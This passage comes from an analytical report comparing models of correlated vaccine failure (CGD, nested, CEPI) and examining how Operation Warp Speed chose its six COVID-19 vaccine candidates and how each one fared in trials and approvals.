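The experts agreed only about adenoviral vectors. All five who answered rated the non-replicating kind high, and three said the replicating kind would be the same. On mRNA, four of seven said low and two said high. Where few people answered, the modellers generally chose medium, so DNA was rated medium even though its only vote was for high.

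The values of C did not come from data on past vaccines either. McDonnell and colleagues simulated ten vaccines on one platform, with a starting input of 50%, and counted how many succeeded in each of 1,000 runs. With C at 100%, all ten succeeded or all ten failed. With C at 25%, any number of successes was about equally likely. They made 25% the standard value, then halved it for platforms rated low and doubled it for those rated high.

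An even spread is a reasonable starting point for someone who has no idea how closely vaccines on a platform resemble each other, but it is odd that a C of 25% produces one. In a single phase, the formula gives ten successes out of ten in only 0.7% of runs, compared with 9% under an even spread. The extra spread presumably comes from carrying each change over to the other phases. If so, final approvals are more closely linked than the value of C suggests.

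The ratings also conflict with the nested model. In that model, the correlation is 0.30 between two phase 3 vector vaccines in the same subcategory and 0.36 between two RNA vaccines. The RNA figure is higher because the model gives the RNA platform itself a higher risk of failure. In the CGD model, the corresponding figures for phase 3 results are 0.50 and 0.125. The models define success differently, so their figures aren't strictly comparable, but they rank the two platforms in opposite order.

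### Six vaccines and a 79% chance

McDonnell and colleagues forecast how many of the six OWS vaccines would win approval by September 2023. The right-hand column below shows what six independent vaccines would give if each had the same chance and the average number of approvals stayed at 1.43:

| Approvals | CGD forecast | Independent vaccines |
|---|---|---|
| At least one | 78.6% | 80.5% |
| At least two | 43.5% | 43.8% |
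| At least three | 16.6% | 15.1% |

The columns are nearly the same. The CGD model's elaborate links between vaccines lower OWS's chance of at least one approval by only about two percentage points. In the nested model, the links lower a similar portfolio's chance by ten points, from 84% to 74%.

Most of the difference comes from the overall hurdle, which the CGD model lacks. No single cause in that model can make vaccines on every platform fail, so with 235 candidates the chance of no approval is only 0.5%. In the nested model, that chance is at least 10%. McDonnell and colleagues acknowledge that a large mutation in the virus could undermine every vaccine, but they didn't model it. They did include a shared delay, so that in 30% of runs some event slows every phase 3 trial by half.

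They also tried more pessimistic inputs, lowering each probability by one standard deviation of the experts' answers and lengthening the timelines by half. The chance of at least one OWS approval then fell to just under 55%, and the chance that no vaccine in the world would succeed rose to almost 20%. With optimistic inputs, the chance of at least one OWS approval was over 98%. The results therefore depend far more on whether the experts were too optimistic overall than on how closely the outcomes of vaccines on the same platform are linked.

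An error like that would be a shared cause of failure, since it would lower every candidate's odds at once. The headline forecast uses only the average inputs, so it leaves this out. Giving the pessimistic and standard inputs equal weight would put the chance of no vaccine at about 10%, the same as the nested model's overall hurdle.

### Choosing six from the simulated futures

McDonnell and colleagues also used their simulation to look for a better set of six. They started with the vaccine that succeeded in the most runs, which was the one from the Chinese company Sinovac, at 35%. They set those runs aside and searched the remaining 65% for the vaccine that succeeded most often there. That was the BioNTech–Pfizer vaccine, which worked in 30% of them and so added 19.6 points. They repeated the step until they had six:

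| Vaccine | Platform | Success in all runs | Success where earlier picks failed | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sinovac | Inactivated | 35.0% | 35% | 35.0% |
| BioNTech–Pfizer | RNA | 30.3% | 30% | 54.6% |
| Medicago | Protein subunit | 27.4% | 28% | 67.3% |
| Oxford–AstraZeneca | Viral vector | 26.3% | 27% | 76.0% |
| Novavax | Protein subunit | 26.4% | 25% | 82.0% |
| Clover | Protein subunit | 22.0% | 21% | 85.7% |

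In this method, as in the ranking by Ahuja and colleagues, a vaccine counts only for how much it raises the chance that at least one vaccine succeeds.

McDonnell and colleagues present the result as a diversification strategy that carries less risk than OWS, with a 14% chance of no approvals compared with 21%. The gap comes mainly from the six candidates' better individual odds, which average 28% compared with 24% for OWS, and diversification explains little of it. Half of the six are protein-subunit vaccines, but this overlap barely lowers the chance of at least one approval, which is 85.7% and would be 86.1% if all six were independent. Clover's success rate falls only slightly, from 22.0% across all runs to about 21% in the runs where the other five failed.

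Much of that advantage comes from Sinovac's vaccine, which the US government probably couldn't have bought. Without it, the other five candidates have about a 78% chance of at least one approval, roughly the same as OWS's six. McDonnell and colleagues blame vaccine nationalism for raising the risk to both Americans and Chinese. Their figures support buying abroad, but more because the most promising candidate was foreign than because it used a different technology.

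### CEPI's choice in 2018

CEPI faced a similar problem before the pandemic, when it wanted platforms that could respond quickly to an unknown disease. *Prioritizing investments in rapid response vaccine technologies for emerging infections* (Gouglas and Marsh, 2021) describes the analysis behind its decision. CEPI had to choose among 16 preclinical projects on five types of platform. Together they would have cost $390 million, and CEPI had $140 million.

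Reviewers estimated seven probabilities for each project, including the probability that the team was competent, that the vaccines would protect people and that the platform would stay in use. Multiplying the seven gave the project's chance of success. Gouglas and Marsh assumed that projects on the same platform succeed or fail independently when they calculated the chance that at least one would succeed. Under this assumption, two RNA projects with a 20% chance each have a 36% chance (1 − 0.8²) of producing at least one success.

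The case for spreading money across platforms came from a survey in which Gouglas and Marsh asked 48 reviewers, CEPI staff and scientific advisers to choose repeatedly among three imaginary portfolios with different chances of success on each platform. They used these choices to estimate how much people valued each improvement. Raising RNA's chance of success from 0% to 30% was worth 1.31 units, but raising it from 30% to 60% was worth only 0.36. The first 30 percentage points were worth 1.17 for viral vectors, and the first 28 were worth 0.83 for DNA. By these values, it was better to start on another platform than to keep improving RNA.

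Suppose CEPI has already funded one RNA project with a 20% chance of success. With these values, a second RNA project with the same chance adds 0.51 units, while a viral-vector project with the same chance adds 0.78. The vector project adds more even though the calculation includes no correlation between projects.

The highest-value portfolio had two RNA projects, two viral-vector projects and two protein projects, the same mix that OWS arrived at two years later. But when Gouglas and Marsh drew new values for the uncertain inputs 10,000 times, this portfolio had only a 54% probability of beating the runner-up, which had one fewer protein project, one more vector project and a DNA project. After further checks, CEPI's board dropped a vector project and a protein project from the six.

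The preference for variety also mattered less than planned. The survey used early estimates of success, which the reviewers lowered sharply after meeting in person. With the lower estimates, even several projects together often failed to reach the point at which a platform's extra value falls off, so the best portfolios differed only slightly from those CEPI would have got by ranking projects on chance of success per dollar.

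### Simulations and surveys without a model of correlation

In April 2020, Vladimir Shnaydman and Jack Scannell published a simpler simulation in *COVID-19 Vaccines* (Applied Clinical Trials). It gave each of 80 candidates, nearly all preclinical, the same odds, with about a 10% chance of eventual approval. In 1,000 runs, there was about a 40% chance of no approval within 18 months and a 67% chance of at most one. They assumed that the candidates were independent, and wrote that this would tend to understate the risk because success probably correlates within a technology.

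In the article's model, expanding the field from 80 candidates to 120 raised the chance of an approval within 18 months from about 60% to 70%. Raising each candidate's overall chance of success by a tenth, from 10% to 11%, reportedly raised the chance of an approval to 80%. But if the candidates are independent and nothing else changes, that increase can raise the chance of at least one success by at most a tenth, from 60% to 66%. The run probably raised the candidates' chances by more than the article describes, so it offers little support for the conclusion that easing the efficacy standard helps more than speeding up trials.

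Shnaydman's follow-up that October, *Simulation Model for Productivity, Risk and GDP Impact Forecasting* (Applied Clinical Trials, 2020), added a link between vaccines on the same platform. Like the CGD model, it raises a platform's chance of success after one of its vaccines succeeds and lowers it after one fails, but it keeps that chance between a floor and a ceiling. In his example, a first failure cuts the chance from 52% to 42%, and three successes then lift it to the maximum of 67%. The limits prevent the runaway jumps that the CGD rule allows, but they also mean the model can never treat a platform as hopeless, however many of its vaccines fail. Shnaydman also looked for links between platforms but left them out because he found no robust evidence of any.

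Surveys from the time were mostly about dates. A McGill University-led team surveyed 28 vaccine experts in late June 2020, according to McGill Reporter's *Expert opinion*. On average, the experts' best guess for when the American or Canadian public could get a vaccine was September or October 2021, with June 2021 as the earliest and July 2022 as the latest. They gave a four in ten chance that the first large trial would fail to show efficacy, and a one in three chance that the first widely used vaccine would end up with a serious safety warning.

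Ordinary people in both countries gave similar answers that summer. *Relationship between lay and expert perceptions of COVID-19 vaccine development timelines* found that lay and expert estimates were only about two months apart where they differed significantly, and that both groups were too pessimistic. A larger survey, *Expert Opinions on the Most Promising Treatments and Vaccine Candidates for COVID-19*, reached over 1,000 virus researchers in May 2020. Most thought a vaccine likely within 18 months, and they rated the Oxford and Moderna candidates the most promising.

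These surveys don't help much in choosing a portfolio. A forecast of when the first vaccine will arrive reflects the forecaster's beliefs about shared failure, but readers can't work out those beliefs from the date. Two experts could both answer "September 2021", one expecting several vaccines to work and the other expecting a single lucky success. Buyers also needed to know how much the McGill experts would lower their estimate of the second large trial's chance of success if the first one failed.

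### Three ways to represent shared failure

The nested model and the CGD model both answer that question, and they answer it differently. The CEPI analysis treats the two trials as unrelated:

| | Nested model | CGD model | CEPI analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| What links two vaccines | An obstacle they share | Earlier results on the platform | Nothing |
| Chance for a vector vaccine after a similar one fails | Falls from 29% to 20% | Falls from 50% to 25% in phase 3 | Unchanged |
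| Chance for a protein vaccine after a vector vaccine fails | Falls from 29% to 28% | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Main reason to diversify | Obstacles differ between platforms | Results differ between platforms | Advisers value variety |

With nested conditions, the planner has to state what might go wrong and how many vaccines each problem would affect. This makes the assumptions easy to dispute one at a time. It is also the only one of the three approaches that can include a problem that stops every vaccine. However, it requires probabilities that nobody can measure directly.

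Updating the odds after each trial suits a programme that can add and drop candidates as it goes. But the CGD rule treats all scientific failures alike, and it ignores commercial failures, such as a small company running out of money. If a vector vaccine failed because people were already immune to the carrier virus, other vaccines using that carrier would be more likely to fail too. A failure caused by the wrong dose would be much weaker evidence against them, yet the rule would lower their odds by the same amount.

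Preferences are useful when a funder has no credible figures for correlation, as was the case for CEPI in 2018, but the reasons behind them can be unclear. An adviser might value a second RNA success less because RNA projects tend to fail together, or because the first success already meets the need. Gouglas and Marsh could not determine why people valued different platforms as they did. If a belief about shared failure was part of the reason, adding correlation to the probabilities would count the same risk twice. A funder also can't use the resulting score to work out how likely it is that every project fails.

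The CGD model and the CEPI analysis both group vaccines only by platform. They treat an mRNA vaccine and a viral-vector vaccine as unrelated even when both target the spike protein, although CGD warned that the world might be relying too heavily on that target.

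## How did Operation Warp Speed choose its candidates?

OWS planned to include two candidates on each of four platforms. The fullest account of this rule comes from Moncef Slaoui, the programme's chief adviser and a former head of vaccines at GlaxoSmithKline (GSK), and Matthew Hepburn, an official at the Department of Defense. They set out their criteria in *Developing Safe and Effective Covid Vaccines* (Slaoui and Hepburn, 2020), published in the New England Journal of Medicine on 26 August, after OWS had announced deals for six vaccines. The evidence for earlier months is mostly fact sheets and press reports, some of which rely on unnamed officials.

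### From a hundred candidates to six

On 11 May 2020, the World Health Organization counted 110 COVID-19 vaccines in development, eight of them in small human trials. A vaccine veteran quoted in Science's *Unveiling 'Warp Speed,' the White House's America-First Push for a Coronavirus Vaccine* (2020) dismissed half as coming from companies with "three guys, an administrative assistant, and a dog". In the same article, published on 14 May, an unnamed official said OWS had already cut its list to 14 candidates and planned to push ahead with eight.

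The government announced OWS the next day. It confirmed the 14 candidates but gave the next target as "about seven", according to the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) fact sheet *Explaining Operation Warp Speed* (2020). Officials hoped that three or four vaccines would clear final testing in time for use by early 2021.

Before OWS began, HHS had announced $456 million for Johnson & Johnson's vaccine on 30 March and up to $483 million for Moderna's on 16 April. The official who spoke to Science said the organisers worried that government money was "heavily weighted" towards two candidates, one using mRNA and one using an adenovirus, and that neither technology had yet led to an approved vaccine. These descriptions fit Moderna's and Johnson & Johnson's vaccines. So OWS diversified partly to balance the government's earlier investments.

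In early June, the New York Times named five finalists: AstraZeneca, Johnson & Johnson, Merck, Moderna and Pfizer. BioPharma Dive reported that HHS declined to comment, and cited a Bloomberg report that two more companies were apparently in the final group. That would make seven, the same number NPR gave on 12 June in *Questions About How Crash Program Is Picking Coronavirus Vaccines To Back* (2020).

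AstraZeneca had signed in May. HHS announced deals with Novavax on 7 July, Pfizer on 22 July, and Sanofi and GSK on 31 July, which brought the total to six. In late August, Slaoui and Hepburn wrote that the portfolio had eight vaccines, but they named only six. They also did not list the original 14, so outsiders could not compare the vaccines OWS chose with the ones it rejected.

### What a candidate had to show

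Slaoui and Hepburn give four criteria:

- **Early data.** The developer needed robust results from the laboratory, animals or early human trials suggesting that the vaccine could be safe and effective.
- **Timing.** With help from OWS, the vaccine had to be able to enter phase 3 between July and November 2020 and produce efficacy results by mid-2021.
- **Manufacturing.** The platform had to allow fast production, and the developer had to show that it could reliably make more than 100 million doses by mid-2021.
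- **Platform.** The vaccine had to use one of the four platforms that OWS thought most likely to work.

The four platforms were mRNA, non-replicating viral vectors, protein subunits with an adjuvant, and replicating viral vectors. A replicating vector multiplies in the body, so it reaches more cells and they make more spike protein.

The timing rule excluded slower projects, even promising ones. According to the *7.30 OWS Briefing Transcript*, an official told reporters on 30 July that there might be "great vaccine candidates" due to reach the market in January 2022, but that OWS was not interested in investing in them.

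In practice, OWS applied its rule on early data more loosely. HHS committed money to Johnson & Johnson's vaccine four months before its first human trial, and Sanofi and GSK had not finished their preclinical work when they signed. OWS had planned to compare its leading candidates in hamsters and monkeys and drop the worst. In September, an interviewer from Science (2020) suggested that nearly everything seemed to work in monkeys. Slaoui replied that OWS would have stopped any vaccine that failed the test or made the disease worse, but that this had not happened. The animal studies could detect a vaccine that failed or did harm, but they did little to distinguish between the other candidates.

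Two of the other criteria concerned what a developer might achieve later, so OWS had to judge plans as well as results. Sanofi and GSK expected their candidate to be well into phase 3 by the end of 2020. According to GAO, it was the only one of the six candidates that had not started phase 3 by the end of January 2021.

Slaoui and Hepburn wanted eight varied vaccines to reduce the risk that problems with safety, efficacy, manufacturing or scheduling would make the whole programme fail. Variety might also let officials choose the best platform for each group of people, such as older adults or children. Developing eight vaccines in parallel would improve the chance of delivering 300 million doses in the first half of 2021, which would take three successes at 100 million doses each.

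The June fact sheet gave a target of 300 million doses by January 2021. By August, Slaoui and Hepburn were aiming for tens of millions around the end of 2020 and the full 300 million by mid-2021.

### What happened to the fourth platform

The six vaccines that OWS announced covered three of the four platforms, all but the replicating vector. The company most closely linked to that platform was Merck, which had two such candidates. V590, which Merck developed with the non-profit IAVI, used the same carrier virus as the company's Ebola vaccine. V591 used a weakened measles virus.

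Merck did receive some federal money for vaccine research. Inside Precision Medicine's *Merck Discontinues Development of 2 COVID-19 Vaccines* puts the initial funding for V590 at about $38 million, a small sum beside the billion dollars or more that each of the other companies was promised. (Merck's much larger OWS deal, worth about $356 million according to Medical Xpress (2021), was for a treatment.)

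Press reports repeatedly listed Merck in the portfolio, but OWS never announced a large vaccine contract with it. CIDRAP, an infectious-disease centre at the University of Minnesota, identified the Merck vaccine on the June list as the one based on the Ebola vaccine. In late August, a Merck spokeswoman would not tell Bloomberg whether the company had reached an agreement with the government. In September, Slaoui showed a slide with a "TBD" entry for a single-dose live attenuated vaccine, possibly taken by mouth. This closely matched Merck's work, according to Bloomberg's *Next 'warp speed' vaccine matches Merck experimental product*. Bloomberg called it the final vaccine OWS planned to add, which suggests the plan had already shrunk from eight vaccines to seven.

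Neither OWS nor Merck seems to have explained publicly why no large contract followed. The most likely reason is timing. V591 was due to enter its first human trial in August, according to Bloomberg's *Operation Warp Speed Hedges Bets on Different Vaccine Platforms*, and the criteria required phase 3 by November. Merck could in principle have met that deadline, since Johnson & Johnson began its first trial in late July and phase 3 on 22 September. But according to Griffin's *Merck ends development of two COVID-19 vaccines after weak trial results* (2021), Merck didn't finish recruiting its first participants until near the end of the year, when Pfizer and Moderna were preparing to report late-stage results.

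Merck dropped both vaccines on 25 January 2021, after they provoked weaker immune responses than natural infection or other COVID-19 vaccines (Merck, 2021). Merck and IAVI planned to keep studying V590's platform, testing whether a different route into the body, or changes to the carrier virus or the spike, would give better responses (IAVI, 2021).

OWS avoided a large loss by waiting. It spent about $38 million on V590's early development and never paid to mass-produce doses. This looks like the staged approach of ordinary drug companies, and it worked here because other vaccines were further ahead. If those had failed, the US would have had no replicating-vector doses in stock, even with good results from Merck.

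### What the government paid for

The table shows the deals HHS had announced by the end of August 2020. The amounts come from a later edition of HHS's *Explaining Operation Warp Speed*, and most are approximations or upper limits.

| Developer | Platform | Value | First order | What the government paid for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderna | mRNA | $2.46 billion | 100 million doses | Development, manufacturing and doses |
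| Pfizer and BioNTech | mRNA | $1.95 billion | 100 million doses | Doses only |
| AstraZeneca and Oxford | Non-replicating vector | $1.2 billion | 300 million doses | Development, manufacturing and doses |
| Johnson & Johnson (Janssen) | Non-replicating vector | $1.46 billion | 100 million doses | Development, manufacturing and doses |
| Novavax | Protein subunit | $1.6 billion | 100 million doses | Development, manufacturing and doses |
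| Sanofi and GSK | Protein subunit | $2 billion | 100 million doses | Development, manufacturing and doses |

HHS describes the Novavax deal as manufacturing support. The entry for development is based on Slaoui's statement in BioCentury's *Slaoui on Warp Speed's successes, limitations and lessons* (2021) that the government paid for research and manufacturing at all five companies other than Pfizer. He said the government took on 80% or 100% of the financial risk. OWS officials also worked with those companies every day and had the final say on the design of their trials.

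Pfizer paid for its own development and factories. The government promised to buy 100 million doses if the FDA authorised or licensed the vaccine, and it helped with supplies and distribution. Slaoui described this as an arm's-length relationship in which Pfizer carried all the financial risk, and said OWS contributed mainly by giving the company a financial incentive to take that risk. Pfizer did not consider itself part of OWS.

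The six deals come to about $10.7 billion, of which roughly $8.7 billion was at-risk investment in the strict sense. Taking on that risk did not make the successful doses much cheaper. By December, HHS had committed $4.1 billion to Moderna's vaccine, including development and trials, and ordered 200 million doses, which works out to $20.50 a dose. Pfizer's doses cost $19.50 each. But if both vaccines had failed, the government would have lost its money on Moderna's and owed nothing for Pfizer's.

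### Two per platform as a rule of thumb

Nothing in the public record shows that OWS used a quantitative model of how likely candidates were to fail together. Slaoui and Hepburn give no such estimate for two vaccines on one platform, and no chance of success for any candidate or platform. GAO repeats their criteria without adding a calculation. Slaoui's interviews contain none either, though he told Science that OWS wanted "six or eight vaccines" because some might "hit the wall". The programme may have had private estimates, but on the published evidence "two per platform" was a rule of thumb. The second candidate was a backup in case the first had a flaw, and the other platforms were backups in case the flaw was in the platform itself.

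The nested model gives a rough check on the rule. In late August, Moderna, Pfizer and AstraZeneca were in phase 3, Johnson & Johnson and Novavax had started or finished phase 1, and Sanofi's vaccine was still preclinical. With the model's probabilities for those stages, and each pair in one subcategory, the six have about a 63% chance of producing at least one success. (The earlier figure of 74% assumed that all six were in phase 3.)

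Adding Merck's two candidates, one in phase 1 and one preclinical, raises the chance to about 69%. Adding two mRNA vaccines at the same stages instead would have raised it only to about 64%. By this measure, Slaoui and Hepburn had good reason to want a fourth platform instead of more vaccines on one they already had.

But the rule treats every second candidate as equally useful. In the same calculation, adding Pfizer's vaccine to the other five candidates gains about five percentage points, while adding Johnson & Johnson's gains three and adding Sanofi's gains just over two. Sanofi's is also the second most expensive deal in the table. Its value is low because it was at an early stage of development, which the rule ignores. A planner who cared about total doses would value it more, since even a late second protein vaccine could add supply.

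The rule also doesn't account for how similar the vaccines on each platform are. The CGD model treats adenoviral vector vaccines as much more closely linked to each other than mRNA vaccines are. If that was right, a second mRNA vaccine was better insurance than a second vector vaccine, and OWS might have done better with an uneven split. Like the CGD model, a count by platform also misses any weaknesses shared across platforms.

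The rule also included no reason for choosing two, and the nested model favoured 27 candidates in all. The timing criterion worked against diversification by delivery date. A vaccine due in January 2022 would have been nearly worthless if the early ones worked, but very valuable if they all failed. OWS judged each candidate by whether it could meet the deadline, so it had little room for a vaccine useful mainly as a late backup.

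### Objections at the time

Critics complained first about secrecy. Nicole Lurie, who had led pandemic preparedness at HHS under President Obama and was advising CEPI, told NPR that she could not tell whether OWS was choosing candidates on scientific or economic grounds. Others feared the secrecy would weaken public trust in the vaccines. A source linked to the project called the selection "chaotic", according to Fierce Pharma's *After Operation Warp Speed picks 5 finalists, experts question why some vaccines were left out*. HHS replied that it would update the public at scientific milestones, such as trial results.

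The August article answered part of this complaint by publishing the criteria, but it gave no scores and no reasons for rejecting any candidate. These omissions mattered more because Slaoui had sat on the board of one of the companies, Moderna, and owned shares in another, GSK. He told Science (2021) that he had resigned from the board and agreed to sell his Moderna shares. He kept the GSK shares but offered to give any gain during his tenure to research. He also said in September that General Gustave Perna, the chief operating officer, made the final decisions. None of this suggests that he favoured either company, but the public could not check whether he had.

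Lurie also thought that OWS was narrowing the field too early, on too little data. Later studies might find problems with the chosen vaccines, and by then the companies left out might have dropped theirs. Scott Gottlieb, a former head of the FDA, noted that trial sites were scarce and the finalists would get priority, so choosing finalists would itself slow the vaccines that OWS rejected. This weakens the idea that the wider field would serve as a free backup.

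Gottlieb also objected that the five June finalists included no protein vaccine. He noted that, of the five, only Merck's platform had produced an approved vaccine, and argued that a government trying to spread its risk should include an older approach such as Sanofi's or Novavax's. OWS signed agreements with both companies within two months. It may have been responding to the criticism, but the reports of two more names on the list suggest that the protein vaccines were probably already on it.

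OWS deliberately left out inactivated vaccines, at least by September. Slaoui told Science that an inactivated vaccine against respiratory syncytial virus (RSV), a common cause of lung infections, had made the disease worse in the 1960s. He also saw a biosafety risk in growing trillions of live virus particles in 20,000-litre tanks before killing them. The biosafety risk was the stronger reason for a programme in a hurry, because high-containment plants were scarce. The RSV result was a reason to test carefully, and OWS was already prepared to stop any vaccine that made disease worse in monkeys. A Chinese inactivated vaccine had protected monkeys by May.

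OWS ruled out Chinese vaccines from the start, and the official who confirmed this in May gave no scientific reason. "We can't partner with Chinese companies," he told Science, adding that the decision was above his pay grade. Seth Berkley, the head of the vaccine alliance GAVI, called the exclusion shortsighted because the Chinese candidates were a couple of months ahead. Slaoui later said that the US would take Chinese vaccines if China had billions of doses left after serving its own people, though he did not expect to need them.

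The ban on Chinese vaccines and the decision not to include an inactivated vaccine ruled out many of the same candidates. By September, China had three inactivated vaccines in efficacy trials, and a month later the CGD model rated one of them, Sinovac's, as the vaccine most likely to succeed. Even without the ban, the portfolio might not have included one, since Slaoui said he would have made "exactly the same decision" about inactivated vaccines at his old company.

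## What became of the six vaccines that Operation Warp Speed backed?

Five of the six vaccines clearly protected people in large trials. Four of those reached Americans, but only two did so in large numbers by mid-2021, OWS's deadline. The sixth, from Sanofi and GSK, came too late for the US market, though a modified version won approval in Europe. OWS had between two and six successes, depending on the definition of success. How wrong the 2020 forecasts were also depends on that definition.

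### What the trials found

In each phase 3 trial, researchers gave some volunteers the vaccine and others a placebo, then counted how many in each group fell ill. In Pfizer's trial, 8 people fell ill in the vaccine group and 162 in a placebo group of the same size, which gives an efficacy of 95%. These counts depend partly on chance, so trial teams also report an interval, a range of efficacy values that fit the data reasonably well. Besides its 50% minimum for efficacy, the FDA wanted the whole interval to be above 30%.

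The participant numbers below for Pfizer, Moderna and Johnson & Johnson come from *Target Product Profile Analysis of COVID-19 Vaccines in Phase III Clinical Trials* (Funk, Laferrière and Ardakani, 2021). Those for AstraZeneca come from *Durability of protection and immunogenicity of AZD1222 (ChAdOx1 nCoV-19) COVID-19 vaccine*, which covers the company's trial in the United States, Chile and Peru.

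| Vaccine | Participants | Efficacy (95% interval) | Illness counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pfizer and BioNTech | 43,448 | 95.0% (90.3–97.6) | Any symptoms, from 7 days after the second dose |
| Moderna | 30,420 | 94.1% (89.3–96.8) | Any symptoms, from 14 days after the second dose |
| AstraZeneca and Oxford | 32,450 | 67.0% (58.9–73.5) | Any symptoms, from 15 days after the second dose |
| Johnson & Johnson | 38,484 | 66.1% (55.0–74.8) | Moderate or severe illness, from 28 days after the only dose |
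| Novavax (UK trial) | Over 15,000 | 89.3% (75.2–95.4) | Any symptoms, from 7 days after the second dose |
| Sanofi and GSK (original strain) | Over 10,000 | 57.9% (26.5–76.7) | Any symptoms, in people with no earlier infection |

AstraZeneca's first results were harder to interpret. *Safety and efficacy of the ChAdOx1 nCoV-19 vaccine (AZD1222) against SARS-CoV-2* (Voysey, Clemens and colleagues, January 2021) reported an overall efficacy of 70.4% among volunteers in Britain and Brazil. That figure combined 62.1% efficacy in people who received the planned two full doses with 90% in a smaller group who received a weaker first dose by mistake. The later US-led trial gave everyone in the vaccine group full doses, so its efficacy estimate of 67.0% is the better guide. Protection against severe disease was higher, at about 92% over six months, though that estimate is based on only 18 cases.

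The efficacy of Johnson & Johnson's vaccine varied by region. Funk and colleagues give 72% for the United States and 57% for South Africa, where the Beta variant caused nearly all infections. By the end of the trial's blinded period, overall efficacy had dropped to about 53% (interval 47% to 58%). The vaccine still narrowly met the FDA's standard.

Novavax's vaccine also did worse against Beta. *SARS-CoV-2 variants and effectiveness of vaccines* reports an efficacy of 49.4% in a South African trial, but the trial was small and the confidence interval ran from 6% to 73%. Novavax's main trial for the FDA, with nearly 30,000 people in the United States and Mexico, later found an efficacy of 90.4%.

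The trials took place at different times, against different variants, and counted different illnesses, so small differences between their results mean little. *Efficacy, Immunogenicity, and Safety of COVID-19 Vaccines in Randomized Control Trials* (Oh, Purja and colleagues, 2022) compared the vaccines indirectly, through their placebo groups. It ranked Moderna's first and mRNA as the most effective platform. But it found a statistically significant benefit for only three vaccines. AstraZeneca's was not one of them, although the vaccine's US-led trial left little doubt that it worked. The analysis had only nine trials with efficacy data, probably too few for this method.

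### Why the two protein vaccines were late

Protein subunits were the best established of OWS's three platforms, but they turned out to be the slowest.

Sanofi and GSK began the first human trial of their vaccine in September 2020, with 439 adults, according to *A Comprehensive Review of the Protein Subunit Vaccines Against COVID-19*. The volunteers, especially the older ones, produced fewer antibodies than the companies had expected. The companies announced in December that the vaccine would be months late.

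The cause was a faulty measurement. A laboratory can measure how much spike protein a batch contains by using an antibody that sticks to the spike. *Translatability scoring in prospective and retrospective COVID drug development cases* explains that Sanofi's antibody also stuck to proteins left over from the cells that had produced the spike. The test therefore overstated the amount of spike, so the volunteers received a much weaker dose than planned.

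Sanofi and GSK corrected the dose and started again in February 2021 with 722 adults, testing 5, 10 and 15 micrograms. This time, between 95% and 100% of participants developed neutralising antibodies. Phase 3 began in late May, about ten months after Pfizer's and Moderna's. By then, much of the population in rich countries had already been vaccinated, and new variants were replacing the strain that Sanofi had designed its vaccine against.

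The companies also tested a version that targeted two strains, the original and Beta. CIDRAP's *Trial* describes a study of 12,924 people in eight countries, three quarters of whom had already had COVID-19. *Sanofi-GSK COVID-19 vaccine effective against omicron* (Buntz, 2022) reports an overall efficacy of 64.7%. Efficacy was about 75% in people with an earlier infection but only 30.9% in those without one. The overall figure is therefore a poor guide to how well the vaccine would have worked in 2020, when hardly anyone had been infected.

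Novavax's vaccine worked in its first large trial, but the company, which had never brought a vaccine to market, struggled to produce enough doses at commercial scale. This delayed the start of its US phase 3 trial by two months, to late December 2020. In January 2021, GAO rated all six vaccines on a nine-level scale of technical maturity. It put Novavax at level 6, alongside Sanofi, because Novavax had made only pilot batches under full quality controls. AstraZeneca and Johnson & Johnson were at level 7, and the two mRNA vaccines were at level 8.

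Novavax announced its US results in June 2021 but did not apply to the FDA until January 2022. The company had to show that different factories were making the same product, which required tests of each batch's purity and potency that the FDA would accept. Developing those tests took months. The press reported in October 2021 that some batches had fallen well short of the purity the FDA expected. The FDA authorised the vaccine in July 2022, 13 months after the US results.

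Both companies were delayed by problems with measuring and making the protein, even though protein vaccines were well established. Their long record was good evidence that a protein vaccine could protect people, but it did not guarantee that a particular company could produce one quickly.

### From the laboratory to American arms

By May 2023, when the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) stopped its regular count, Americans had received about 675 million doses. The two mRNA vaccines accounted for about 97% of them.

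| Vaccine | First US authorisation | US doses to May 2023 | What happened later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pfizer and BioNTech | 11 December 2020 | About 400 million | Full FDA licence in August 2021 |
| Moderna | 18 December 2020 | About 250 million | Full FDA licence in January 2022 |
| Johnson & Johnson | 27 February 2021 | About 19 million | US authorisation ended in June 2023 at the company's request |
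| Novavax | 13 July 2022 | Fewer than 100,000 | Full FDA licence in May 2025 |
| AstraZeneca and Oxford | None | None | EU authorisation ended in May 2024 at the company's request |
| Sanofi and GSK | None | None | EU approved a Beta-strain booster in November 2022; approval ended in 2024 |

In 2025, the FDA limited the three vaccines that remained on the US market to people aged 65 or over and younger people at higher risk. Sanofi had agreed in 2024 to help sell one of the three, Novavax's.

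AstraZeneca's vaccine missed the US market mainly because it was late. Its US trial stopped for nearly seven weeks in autumn 2020, after a British volunteer developed a neurological illness. When the results arrived in March 2021, the US already had three authorised vaccines and had ordered enough of them for every adult. AstraZeneca never applied for emergency authorisation, and it gave up on a US licence in 2022. Elsewhere, the vaccine was one of the most widely used of the pandemic, with about 3 billion doses supplied.

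Johnson & Johnson's vaccine was authorised on time but contributed little. Contamination at a factory cut its supply, and reports of rare blood clots reduced demand. The government had ordered 100 million doses, but Americans had received only about 12 million by the end of June 2021.

### Two successes or six?

The first definition of success below is efficacy above 50%. The second is authorisation by any stringent regulator, a World Health Organization category that includes the FDA, the EU and the regulators of Japan, Canada and Switzerland. The third is authorisation in the United States. The last is OWS's own manufacturing criterion of more than 100 million doses by mid-2021, applied here only to doses supplied to the United States.

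| Vaccine | Efficacy above 50% | Any stringent regulator | US authorisation | Large US supply by mid-2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pfizer and BioNTech | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Moderna | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Johnson & Johnson | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Novavax | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| AstraZeneca and Oxford | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Sanofi and GSK | Doubtful | Modified version only | No | No |
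| **Total** | **5 or 6** | **5 or 6** | **4** | **2** |

Sanofi's vaccine is the only one whose score is unclear under the first two definitions. The original version's estimated efficacy was above 50%, but the lower end of its confidence interval was below the FDA's floor of 30%. The EU approved a version that used the Beta variant's spike protein, and only for people who had already had another COVID-19 vaccine. That was not the product OWS had ordered, so five seems the fairer count.

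The count falls from five to two mostly for reasons that have little to do with whether the vaccines protected people. AstraZeneca's vaccine drops out under the third definition because the United States no longer needed it. Johnson & Johnson's drops out under the fourth because of poor supply and demand, and Novavax's because of its long delay. A government that needs vaccines quickly would still count these as failures.

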